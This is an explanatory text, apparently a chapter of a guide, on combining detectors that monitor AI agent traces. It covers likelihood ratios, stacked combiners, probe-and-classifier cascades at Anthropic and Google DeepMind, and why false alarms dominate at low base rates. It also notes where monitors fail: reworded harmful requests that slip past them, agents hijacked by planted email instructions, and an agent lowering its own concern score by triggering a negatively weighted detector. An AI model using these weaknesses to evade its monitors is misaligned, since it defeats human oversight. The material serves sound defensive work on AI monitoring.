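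*Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission* (Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, 2007) uses the logarithmic form of the theorem, which turns the multiplication into addition. The three flags contribute 2.08, 0.41 and 1.39, or 3.87 in total. Adding the log of the starting odds, −9.21, gives −5.34, which converts back to the same 0.48%.

The result is low because harmless traces are far more common than problematic ones. On an average day, all three detectors flag 2.4 of the 100 problematic traces (40% × 30% × 20%) and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones (5% × 20% × 5%).

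A missing flag is evidence too. The keyword detector leaves 60% of problematic traces and 95% of harmless ones unflagged, so the absence of a keyword flag has a likelihood ratio of 60/95, or 0.63. For sentiment the figure is 0.88 and for anomaly 0.84. Every combination of flags then has its own ratio:

| Detectors that flag the trace | Problematic traces a day | Harmless traces a day | Combined likelihood ratio |
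|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4 | 500 | 48 |
| Keyword and anomaly | 5.6 | 2,000 | 28 |
| Keyword and sentiment | 9.6 | 9,499 | 10.1 |
| Keyword only | 22.4 | 37,996 | 5.9 |
| Sentiment and anomaly | 3.6 | 9,499 | 3.8 |
| Anomaly only | 8.4 | 37,996 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment only | 14.4 | 180,482 | 0.8 |
| None | 33.6 | 721,928 | 0.47 |

A trace with only a sentiment flag has a ratio below 1, so it is less likely to be problematic than a trace picked at random. The OR rule raises an alert for it anyway, and these traces make up 180,482 of that rule's 278,000 false alarms.

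Sometimes a detector returns nothing, for instance because a judge call fails. Brümmer and colleagues had this problem with recordings in which one system found no speech, and entered a log likelihood ratio of 0, meaning no evidence either way. This is only right if failures are equally common on problematic and harmless traces. Leong gives a reason for doubt. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, sometimes spent its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software then read as a default score. To get a valid score half the time, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit between the two, an empty answer would itself be a warning sign. (The harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in length as well as content, so harmfulness may not be the cause.)

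### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the detectors are independent within each class of trace. If we ran the keyword detector twice, for example, the likelihood ratios of its two flags would multiply to 8 × 8 = 64, although the second flag adds no information.

In practice, overlap is less obvious. Suppose the keyword and anomaly detectors both react to security code, which contains listed words and looks unlike ordinary traffic. Among the traces the keyword detector flags, half of the problematic ones and half of the harmless ones contain such code, and the anomaly detector flags exactly those. Each detector still has the rates in the first table (the anomaly detector reaches its 5% by also flagging some harmless traces without listed words). But once the keyword detector has flagged a trace, an anomaly flag is equally likely whether the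 trace is problematic or harmless, so its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 4.

The correct ratio for all three flags is now 8 × 1.5 × 1 = 12, and the probability is 0.12%. The monitor that multiplies still shows 0.48%, four times the correct value. The traces flagged by all three detectors now include 6 problematic ones and 5,000 harmless ones a day, up from 500 harmless ones before.

Double counting also puts traces in the wrong order, so the overlap matters even to a developer who only wants a ranking. Multiplication gives 28 for traces with both keyword and anomaly flags, and 10.1 for traces with both keyword and sentiment flags. The correct figures are 7 and 12, so reviewers who start at the top would read the weaker cases first.

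Overlap between detectors can weaken or strengthen the combined evidence. If two detectors often flag the same problematic trace but almost never the same harmless one, a flag from both is stronger evidence than the product of their likelihood ratios implies. The developer has to check how often both detectors flag the same trace, separately for problematic and harmless traces.

Kittler and colleagues checked this for their face and voice data and found that measurements from different sources were mostly weakly correlated. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, staff changes prevented the check, so they could only hope that independence held approximately. Detectors of AI misbehaviour are probably less independent than face and voice measurements, because most of them read the same text.

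Kittler and colleagues also derive a more cautious rule, which assumes that each detector changes the probability only slightly and adds up the changes. In the running example, the probability starts at 0.01%, and the three flags taken separately would raise it by 0.07, 0.005 and 0.03 percentage points. The total is about 0.115%, compared with 0.48% from multiplication. The assumption is false here, since the keyword flag alone makes a problem eight times as probable. But they show that adding is less sensitive than multiplying to errors in the detectors' own probabilities, and adding did best in their face and voice experiment.

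Multiplication also fails when one detector gives the right answer a probability of zero, because the product is then zero whatever the others return. This weakness showed in the digit experiment, where the product rule did worse than any single classifier. However, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found the product among the best rules on digits, and the best for combining linear classifiers. How well the rule works seems to depend on whether any detector produces extreme values that the evidence doesn't justify. A developer can limit the effect of such values by capping every log likelihood ratio, say at 5 in either direction.

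### Training the combiner

A trained combiner learns from labelled traces how much each score is worth when the others are already known. The standard method is stacking, which Wolpert (1992) introduced in *Stacked Generalization*. It works like this:

1. Split the labelled traces into, say, five parts.
2. Train every detector on four parts and let it score the fifth. Repeat this until each part has been left out once.
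3. Put the results in a table, with one row per trace and one column per detector, plus the true label.
4. Train the combiner on this table.
5. Retrain the detectors on all the traces. For a new trace, feed their scores to the combiner.

After the second step, every trace has out-of-fold scores, which come from detectors that weren't trained on it. (Wolpert's own example leaves out one trace at a time, which is thorough but slow.) This matters because a detector can memorise its training data. For example, a word-based classifier that has memorised its 500 problematic traces might score them at 0.99 but do little better than chance on new ones. A combiner trained on the 0.99s would give this detector nearly all the weight, and the monitor would fail on real traffic.

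Brümmer and colleagues used separate data for each stage. They developed their voice systems on recordings from 2004 and earlier, trained the combiner on recordings from 2005, and tested the combined system on recordings from 2006. They warn that scores on data the systems had already used would have been over-optimistic.

Similar traces should also go in the same part. Advani's detector of false success claims performed better when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so a random split can leak information even if no trace occurs twice. A keyword list or an off-the-shelf judge needs no retraining for each part, unless the developer chose the words or wrote the prompt while looking at the same traces.

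The usual combiner is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum plus a constant:

ℓ = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₖsₖ

Training sets the constant and the weights to make the true labels as probable as possible. If the inputs are accurate log likelihood ratios from independent detectors, the best weights are all 1, so the combiner adds the inputs without rescaling them. If the detectors overlap, smaller weights fit the labels better. For two equally good detectors with bell-shaped scores whose correlation is ρ in both classes, the best weight for each is 1/(1 + ρ) times the weight it would get alone. Each gets two thirds of that weight at a correlation of 0.5, and about half as the correlation approaches 1, so that the pair counts about as much as one detector.

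Some weights may come out negative, which Brümmer and colleagues accept. For example, longer traces contain more listed words, so a combiner might give length a negative weight to correct for this. Van Loon and colleagues prefer to forbid negative weights because they are hard to interpret and forbidding them keeps useless inputs out. I also worry that, in a safety monitor, an agent could lower its own concern level by setting off a detector that has a negative weight.

 

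When detectors overlap heavily, the weights can also become unstable, because many different sets of weights fit the labels almost equally well. Developers counter this by penalizing large weights. Van Loon and colleagues explain that one common penalty, the lasso, may keep a single detector from an overlapping group and drop the rest, while another, the elastic net, tends to keep the whole group with moderate weights. The lasso saves computation, but the elastic net lets the monitor rely on the remaining detectors if one stops working.

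The combiner's output also depends on the mix of problematic and harmless traces in its training data. If the two are equally common, an accurate combiner assigns a trace with a likelihood ratio of 48 a 48/49, or 98%, probability of being problematic. In the imagined traffic, the same trace has a probability of 0.48%. Brümmer and colleagues avoid this problem by training the combiner to return a log likelihood ratio, to which the operator adds the log odds for the real base rate.

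Decision trees are the main alternative to logistic regression. They can learn that the meaning of an anomaly flag depends on whether a keyword flag is also present, as in the security code example. Logistic regression with a single weight per detector can't express this. But each branch learns from only part of the data, so trees usually need more labelled traces.

### When there are few problematic examples

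Labelled problematic traces are nearly always scarce. If there are only five, one detector may happen to score all five above every harmless trace. Logistic regression can then always improve its fit by raising that detector's weight, so the weight grows without limit unless there is a penalty on large weights. A sixth problematic trace that the detector scored low would change the result completely.

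In *Predicting Malicious Insider Threat Scenarios Using Organizational Data and a Heterogeneous Stack-Classifier*, Hall, Pitropakis and colleagues (2019) combined five classifiers by a weighted vote to search simulated activity logs for employees who leak company data. Of 7,260 daily records, 18 were malicious. They kept those 18 and a sample of 270 harmless records. The vote caught 14 of the 18 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 270, but such a small set supports only limited conclusions.

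A result of 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The combination had a slightly higher AUROC than the best single classifier and a slightly lower accuracy, and 18 cases can't show which of them is better. Hall and colleagues also chose the five classifiers by their results on the same records, which favours the combination. (One input was whether the employee would still work there the following month, which no live monitor could know.)

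As a rule of thumb, Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, suggest using enough training data for the combined system to make at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold the operator plans to use. Hall's combination made 4 misses and 8 false alarms. A monitor with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would need about 100 problematic traces and 30,000 harmless ones. Better monitors need more data because they make fewer mistakes. At a sensitivity of 95%, the developer would need 600 problematic traces to see 30 misses.

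### Why the likelihood ratio is the best quantity to threshold

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that explains why so many methods aim at the likelihood ratio. Let x be all the detector scores of a trace, and let

L(x) = P(x | problematic) / P(x | harmless)

One rule is to raise an alert when L(x) is above a cutoff k, chosen so that the false positive rate is exactly α. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with a false positive rate of at most α has higher sensitivity. If many traces have L(x) exactly equal to k, the rule raises alerts on a random subset of them to bring the false positive rate up to α.

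Flagging any combination of scores catches some real problems and raises some false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the share of problems that have that combination divided by the share of harmless cases that have it. The best plan is to flag the combinations with the highest ratios first and stop when the false alarms reach the allowed limit.

At the same false positive rate, the likelihood ratio rule catches more problematic traces than a majority vote, which raises an alert when at least two of the three detectors flag a trace. If the detectors are independent, the vote has a false positive rate of 2.15% and catches 21.2 of the 100 problematic traces. The likelihood ratio rule catches 23.2 by flagging every trace in the top three rows of the table of eight combinations and a random quarter of those in the fourth. The vote catches fewer because it flags traces with only sentiment and anomaly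 flags, whose likelihood ratio is 3.8, but not traces with only a keyword flag, whose ratio is 5.9.

Any quantity that rises with the likelihood ratio produces the same alerts. A developer can therefore use the logarithm or the probability as the concern level, provided all traces have the same base rate. Brümmer and de Villiers assign a penalty to each kind of error instead of capping the false positive rate, and the rule with the lowest expected penalty is again a cutoff on the likelihood ratio.

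The lemma assumes that the developer knows both probabilities exactly. Real monitors estimate them, and the security code example showed how a bad estimate can reverse the order of two groups of traces. The lemma also assumes that problematic traces have one fixed distribution of scores. In practice they are a mixture of cheating, deception and sabotage, each with its own typical scores, and the best rule for last month's mixture may be poor for next month's. An agent that learns to avoid the detectors also changes the distribution. The lemma treats all misses as equally bad, as do the counts in the first chapter.

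A third of the problematic traces raise no flags, like the calm plan to deceive in the last chapter. Even perfect estimates would not help with these traces, because they have the lowest likelihood ratio in the table, the same as 721,928 harmless traces.

### From a number to bands

To turn the concern level into bands such as low, medium and high, the developer picks cut points and gives every trace between two of them the same label. With cut points at likelihood ratios of 2 and 20, the imagined traffic divides as follows:

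| Band | Likelihood ratio | Problematic traces a day | Harmless traces a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 or more | 8 | 2,500 |
| Medium | 2 to 20 | 44 | 94,990 |
| Low | Below 2 | 48 | 902,410 |

Bands are easy to attach to actions, such as sending high traces to a reviewer and logging medium ones, but they discard the order within each band. For example, a trace with keyword and sentiment flags (10.1) and one with only an anomaly flag (2.2) are both medium.

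Suppose reviewers can read about 12,000 traces a day. With numeric scores, they read the top three rows of the earlier table and find 17.6 problematic traces on average. With only the bands, they read all the high traces and a random tenth of the medium ones, and find 12.4, almost a third fewer, even though the detectors and the combiner are the same. Storing the numeric score next to the band avoids this loss and lets the operator move the cut points later without rescoring every trace.

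The same loss occurs earlier if each detector sends the combiner a flag instead of a score. Three scores just below their thresholds then look the same as three scores of zero. *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, which tested stacking with three types of learning algorithm, found that the combiner did best when it received each model's confidence as well as its prediction.

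## When does a combination beat the best single detector?

None of the rules in the last chapter guarantees a concern level that is better than the best detector's own score. A second detector improves a monitor if it is informative and makes its mistakes on different traces from the first. It also has to add more catches than lowering the first detector's threshold would for the same number of extra false alarms.

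### How much the misses overlap

Suppose detectors A and B each catch 60 of the 100 problematic traces in a day of the imagined traffic, and each raises 5,000 false alarms. The monitor raises an alert when either detector flags a trace. Suppose also that no harmless trace sets off both, so the pair raises 10,000 false alarms. If the operator instead lowered A's threshold until A alone raised 10,000 false alarms, A would catch 70 problematic traces.

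| Overlap between the 40 misses of A and the 40 of B | Missed by both | Caught by the pair | Caught by A alone with as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Partial (as much as chance predicts) | 16 | 84 | 70 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 70 |

If A and B miss exactly the same traces, adding B is worse than lowering A's threshold, even though B is as good a detector as A. Using both is better whenever they share fewer than 30 misses. Chance alone would produce 16 shared misses, so using both can be better even when the misses overlap somewhat more than that.

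Combining detectors that make different mistakes doesn't always beat the best single detector. For example, a detector that flags 0.5% of all traces at random has misses unrelated to A's, but it would catch on average only 0.2 of the 40 traces that A misses and add about 5,000 false alarms.

If the detectors return scores instead of flags, the condition can be exact. Let d be the gap between a detector's average score on problematic traces and on harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. For two detectors with bell-shaped scores and the same correlation ρ in both classes, the best weighted sum has a gap of

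D = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

If two detectors each have a gap of 3, either one alone catches 46% of problematic traces at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, the best weighted sum of the two catches 50% if their correlation is 0.9, 65% if it is 0.5, and 88% if it is 0.

The second detector adds nothing when d₂ = ρd₁. If the correlation is 0.5 and the first detector has a gap of 3, this happens when the second has a gap of 1.5. The second detector's AUROC of 0.86 would look respectable if it were tested alone, but adding it would not improve this monitor.

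Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) found in *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* that two monitors combined can outperform either alone at the same cost.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The most detailed example from a deployed product is Anthropic's monitor for Claude, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It screens conversations and stops answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of its two detectors is a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the answer. The other is a smaller language model fine-tuned to classify the exchange between user and model.

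Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors and pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain such help. They set every threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This puts single detectors and pairs on an equal footing. To combine two detectors, they averaged their logits, the log odds that a classifier computes before converting them to a probability:

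z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The best pair, the probe and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, let through substantially fewer successful attacks than either did alone. Pairing the same classifier with another about a third its size helped only modestly.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation. The probe and the classifier ranked the same exchanges less similarly than the two classifiers did. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the extra information plausibly comes from the probe's access to the model's internal state. However, the probe was also a better detector than the smaller classifier, so some of its advantage in combination may come from that and not from its different mistakes.

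A weakness of the experiment is that α was tuned for each pair on the test set. Setting α to 0 or 1 amounts to using one detector alone, so a pair tuned this way can't do worse than its better member on those exchanges. The modest gain from two classifiers could therefore come largely from tuning. The gain from the probe is more secure, because equal weights, which need no tuning, came close to the best result.

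In the production version, the two detectors form a cascade, in which a cheap detector reads everything and passes only some traces to a costlier one. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

For example, if the probe returns 2 and the classifier returns −1, the combined score is 0.65. The classifier's output lowers the score but doesn't fully cancel the probe's.

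Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At the same rates, the imagined traffic would produce 55,000 traces for the classifier and 500 alerts.

These figures mean the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, since false alarms can't outnumber alerts. They don't show how many alerts were correct or how many harmful exchanges the system missed, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report either number for live traffic.

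The deployment does show how cheap a combination can be. If c₁ is the cost of the first detector per trace, c₂ the cost of the second, and p the share of traces that reach the second, the average cost of a cascade is

c = c₁ + p × c₂

Anthropic's previous cascade ran a small classifier on all traffic and escalated about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on all traffic, with 77% of it going to the first stage. The probe that replaced this first stage uses almost no compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the probe, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The new cascade therefore uses about 0.055 times the compute of running the larger classifier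 on all traffic, an eighth of what the old one used.

The new system is clearly cheaper, but it is less clear whether it also catches more. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous cascade. At the old rate, they would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time. There was no visible loss of protection, though the new system refused slightly more live traffic than the previous cascade (0.050% against 0.036%).

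### Cascades with two thresholds

Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't flag one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade at Google DeepMind in which the probe can do both. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For a prompt with probe score p, the verdict is:

- harmless if p ≤ τ₁
- whatever a language model decides if τ₁ < p < τ₂
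- harmful if p ≥ τ₂

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, a prompt the probe scores at 0.02 passes, one at 0.97 raises an alert, and one at 0.4 goes to the language model. The language model's output then replaces the probe's rather than being averaged with it.

To see where the thresholds should go, start with the language model deciding every case and sort the prompts by probe score. Now let the probe clear the k prompts with the lowest scores. The error changes by

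L(k) = Σ (loss if the probe clears the prompt − loss if the language model decides)

where the sum runs over those k prompts. A similar sum, R(k), applies to the prompts with the highest scores, which the probe flags. The two choices don't affect each other, so the developer can minimise each sum separately. The cascade makes fewer costly errors than the language model alone only if at least one sum falls below zero. For that to happen, the language model must do worse than the probe on the very prompts where the probe is most certain.

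Kramár and colleagues applied this to prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the probe read the activations of one of its middle layers. Their results suggest that the two detectors have different weaknesses:

| Type of prompt | Probe's error rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | 8.6% missed | 8.6% missed |
| Attack requests inside very long texts | 3.0% missed | 6.1% missed |
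| Attack requests that build up over a conversation | 26.3% missed | 13.5% missed |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% flagged | 14.1% flagged |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% flagged | 0.3% flagged |

The identical figures in the first row don't show whether the detectors missed the same requests. Error rates on separate groups of prompts can suggest that the detectors make complementary mistakes, but confirming this requires comparing their results on each prompt.

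According to Kramár and colleagues, a cascade that sends less than 10% of prompts to the language model misses fewer attacks than the language model alone. They give the share of prompts sent as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Their supporting plot shows a weighted error rather than the miss rate, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a miss. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and the best cascade had a lower error than either.

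That ranking is uncertain because most of the 95% intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the order. The probe's interval covers how much the result would vary if they trained another 100 versions and again picked the one that did best on validation data. The language model's interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set. The cascade's interval combines both, and most of its width comes from the probe. Picking the best of 100 versions instead of a middling one improved the weighted error by 0.8 points on average across probe designs (the median was 0.3), while the probe and the language model are only 0.6 points apart.

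Kramár and colleagues also chose the best cascade by trying thresholds on the test data, which has the same effect as Anthropic's tuning of α. One option is to send every prompt to the language model, so the best cascade can't do worse than the language model on those prompts. They consider choosing thresholds this way harmless because they are tuning so little. The bias is probably small, but the gain is small too.

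The saving is much larger than these uncertainties. A cascade had a lower weighted error than the language model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In the imagined traffic, sending 8% of traces to a judge would take 80,000 calls a day. At four seconds per call, as in Advani's study, about four calls would be running at any moment, compared with 46 if the judge read every trace.

A cascade can also perform worse than its second-stage judge alone, because problematic traces that the first detector clears never reach the judge. This probably explains why the StepShield cascade caught fewer rogue runs than its judge did alone.

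### When detectors share a blind spot

A chat model's refusal is also a detector, so any monitor placed in front of the model adds a second one. The monitor prevents harm only on requests the model would have answered. Karne (2026) tested monitors on this basis in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma 4, an open Google model, answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne also tested four guard models, two probes and Latent Guard, a method that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. On the indirect requests, all seven monitors caught a larger share of those Gemma refused than of those it answered. The share was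 1.1 times as large for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model, and 6.4 times as large for Llama Guard 3, with the other monitors in between.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Karne graded the answers against the original requests, and 297 of the 344 received at least one answer that two graders both rated harmful. This weakens the objection that the monitors rightly ignore the softer versions because they are milder requests.

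Combining monitors barely helped with those 344 requests:

| Monitor | False positive rate | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor (gpt-oss-safeguard) | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, alert if either flags | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, averaged scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |
| Best single monitor, lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, alert if either flags, lower thresholds | 1.8% | 108 |

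With the same number of false alarms, the pair missed only eight fewer requests than the single monitor. The original gap was larger, 108 misses against 153, because the pair was allowed more false alarms. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance predicts, and averaging their scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21. These are simple ways of combining scores, and a trained combiner might do better.

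Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne took the average difference in internal activity between blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activity of Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models. With the text unchanged, the guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. Retraining this guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests cut its miss rate on new requests of the kind in the table from 78% to 6%. Fixing the shared weakness in one detector helped far more than adding other detectors, but the retrained guard also flagged 9% of harmless requests that contain violent words, up from 0.4%.

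Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked whether activations reveal harm that the model's refusals miss. They tested 38 probes and similar methods on 15 open models, using harmful requests reworded to look innocent and harmless ones reworded to look alarming. For each model, they set the threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The models' refusals caught 32% of the harmful requests, a linear probe that read the activations at the end of the request caught 31%, and Latent Guard caught less.

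Latent Guard did better when it read the activations just before the reply. It caught 44%, beat the refusals in 12 of the 15 models and lost in none. But at that point the model has largely settled whether to refuse, so Mishra and colleagues tested whether the score reflects the request or the decision. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π(B) the same for B. Their statistic is

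Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the text, anything that improves the prediction of A's refusals worsens the prediction of B's by the same amount, so Π is 0. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.42 just before the reply. The probability that the model's first word begins a refusal, which measures the decision directly, had a Π of 0.49. Every method that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25, and no method with a Π of 0.18 or less did.

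Much of the apparent gain also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, because they searched replies for stock phrases. A check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that didn't use the stock phrases. Flagging such cases doesn't correct the model, because it had already withheld the harmful help.

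One limit of the design is that it compares the probe with the refusal at the same false alarm rate, whereas a deployed monitor works in addition to the refusal. A probe that catches 31% of harmful requests could still be useful if those requests were different from the 32% that the model refuses. Karne's results make this unlikely, at least for the two probes tested there, which caught about 70% of the refused indirect requests but only 21–22% of the answered ones.

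In the study by Mishra and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, which was trained separately from the models it was checking, caught 40% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the refusals. In Karne's study, it was the weakest guard and missed 321 of the 344 requests. The two studies used different requests and allowed different numbers of false alarms, so a monitor's rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in the other.

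These findings don't contradict Anthropic's. Karne's monitors and the probes in the other study evaluate a request before the model has answered it, while Anthropic's two detectors also monitor the answer. A politely worded request may look innocent even though a detailed answer to it contains openly dangerous material. Anthropic also trained both detectors for one narrow subject, whereas Karne mostly used general-purpose guards. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most. Neither redundancy study covers agents or long written reasoning, where detectors have much more text to process and may disagree more.

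A developer can test for a gain by running the pair and the best single detector on the same problematic traces at the same false positive rate. Only the traces that one catches and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose that out of 100 problematic traces, the pair catches 12 that the single detector misses, and the single detector catches 4 that the pair misses. The pair's detection rate is eight percentage points higher, but two equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

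## Why are most alerts false when the problem is rare?

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of problematic traces and flags only 1% of harmless ones. On a day with 1,000,000 traces, 100 of them problematic, it raises 90 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless traces, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, even though the monitor classifies 99% of harmless traces correctly.

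### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the base rate, S the sensitivity and F the false positive rate. Problematic traces that raise an alert make up a share πS of all traffic, and harmless traces that raise one make up (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem again, written for probabilities instead of odds. With S at 90% and F at 1%, the base rate changes the result as follows:

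| Base rate | Problematic traces a day | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

From each row to the next, the number of true alerts falls by a factor of ten, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row.

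For half the alerts in the last row to be true, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms a day. That requires a false positive rate of 90/999,900, or 0.009%, about one in 11,000 harmless traces. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add ten true alerts a day and increase precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Halving the false positive rate instead would increase precision to 1.8%.

Precision, expressed as the odds that an alert is true, depends on the base rate and on the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate, S/F. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases this ratio by only a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% could increase it a hundredfold. Sensitivity still matters when it is low, because halving S lowers the ratio as much as doubling F does. A stricter threshold reduces both S and F, so it improves precision only if F falls by the larger factor.

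### The same argument in psychology and computer security

Psychologists had this problem with personality tests. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that colleagues tended to confuse two numbers: the share of patients with a diagnosis who show a certain sign, and the share of people with the sign who have the diagnosis. In a monitor, the first number is sensitivity and the second is precision.

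The imagined monitor fails Meehl and Rosen's test badly. It makes 10,009 mistakes a day (10 misses and 9,999 false alarms), while a program that never raises an alert makes 100, all of them misses. Few operators would prefer that program, because a missed act of sabotage usually does far more harm than a false alarm. But the comparison is a good reason to ignore a monitor's overall accuracy, which is 99.0% for this monitor and 99.99% for the program that never raises an alert.

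*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the rate in the running example. If a detector catches every break-in and flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alerts are true. With a sensitivity of 70%, 58% of its alerts are still true. But with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are true, even with perfect sensitivity.

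Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by false alarms rather than by their ability to recognise break-ins. When he compared his requirement with published test results, all the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but he suspected one of the tests was too easy because the harmless traffic varied little between training and testing. He also admitted that his base rates were subjective.

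### Measurements on AI monitors

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents that read planted instructions, for instance in an email, and start working for the attacker. One of their detectors, a logistic regression on how often the agent called each tool and on ten features of its behaviour, such as the length of the run, had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of attacks in new runs and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true alert. If 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%.

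*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests programs that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine. This task differs from monitoring an agent, but the arithmetic is the same. Without database access, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false references and flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were false, its precision would be 4.0%, meaning that 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms.

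The table below compares some of these detectors. The 2% column contains the published figures, and the columns on either side show the formula's results for the same sensitivities and false positive rates.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents: sequence model | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% | 0.15% |
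| Hijacked agents: logistic regression | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.04% |
| References: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 90% | 16.3% | 0.10% |
| References: Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 85% | 10.7% | 0.06% |
| References: DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 84% | 9.4% | 0.05% |
| References: GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 67% | 4.0% | 0.02% |

The DOI lookup, which only checks that a reference's permanent identifier exists, has the lowest false positive rate of the six, but its precision is lower than Opus's because it catches so few problems. Axelsson's emphasis on false alarms is right for detectors that already catch most problems, but in general the ratio S/F is what matters.

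At a base rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in 500 alerts would be true for any of the six or for the StepShield judge described earlier, whose precision would be 0.17%. Both studies set their thresholds without accounting for such a low base rate, and stricter ones would give higher precision. The calculations also assume that real problems are as easy to detect as those in the test sets. Neither study counted true and false alerts on live traffic.

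### How test sets and AUROC hide the problem

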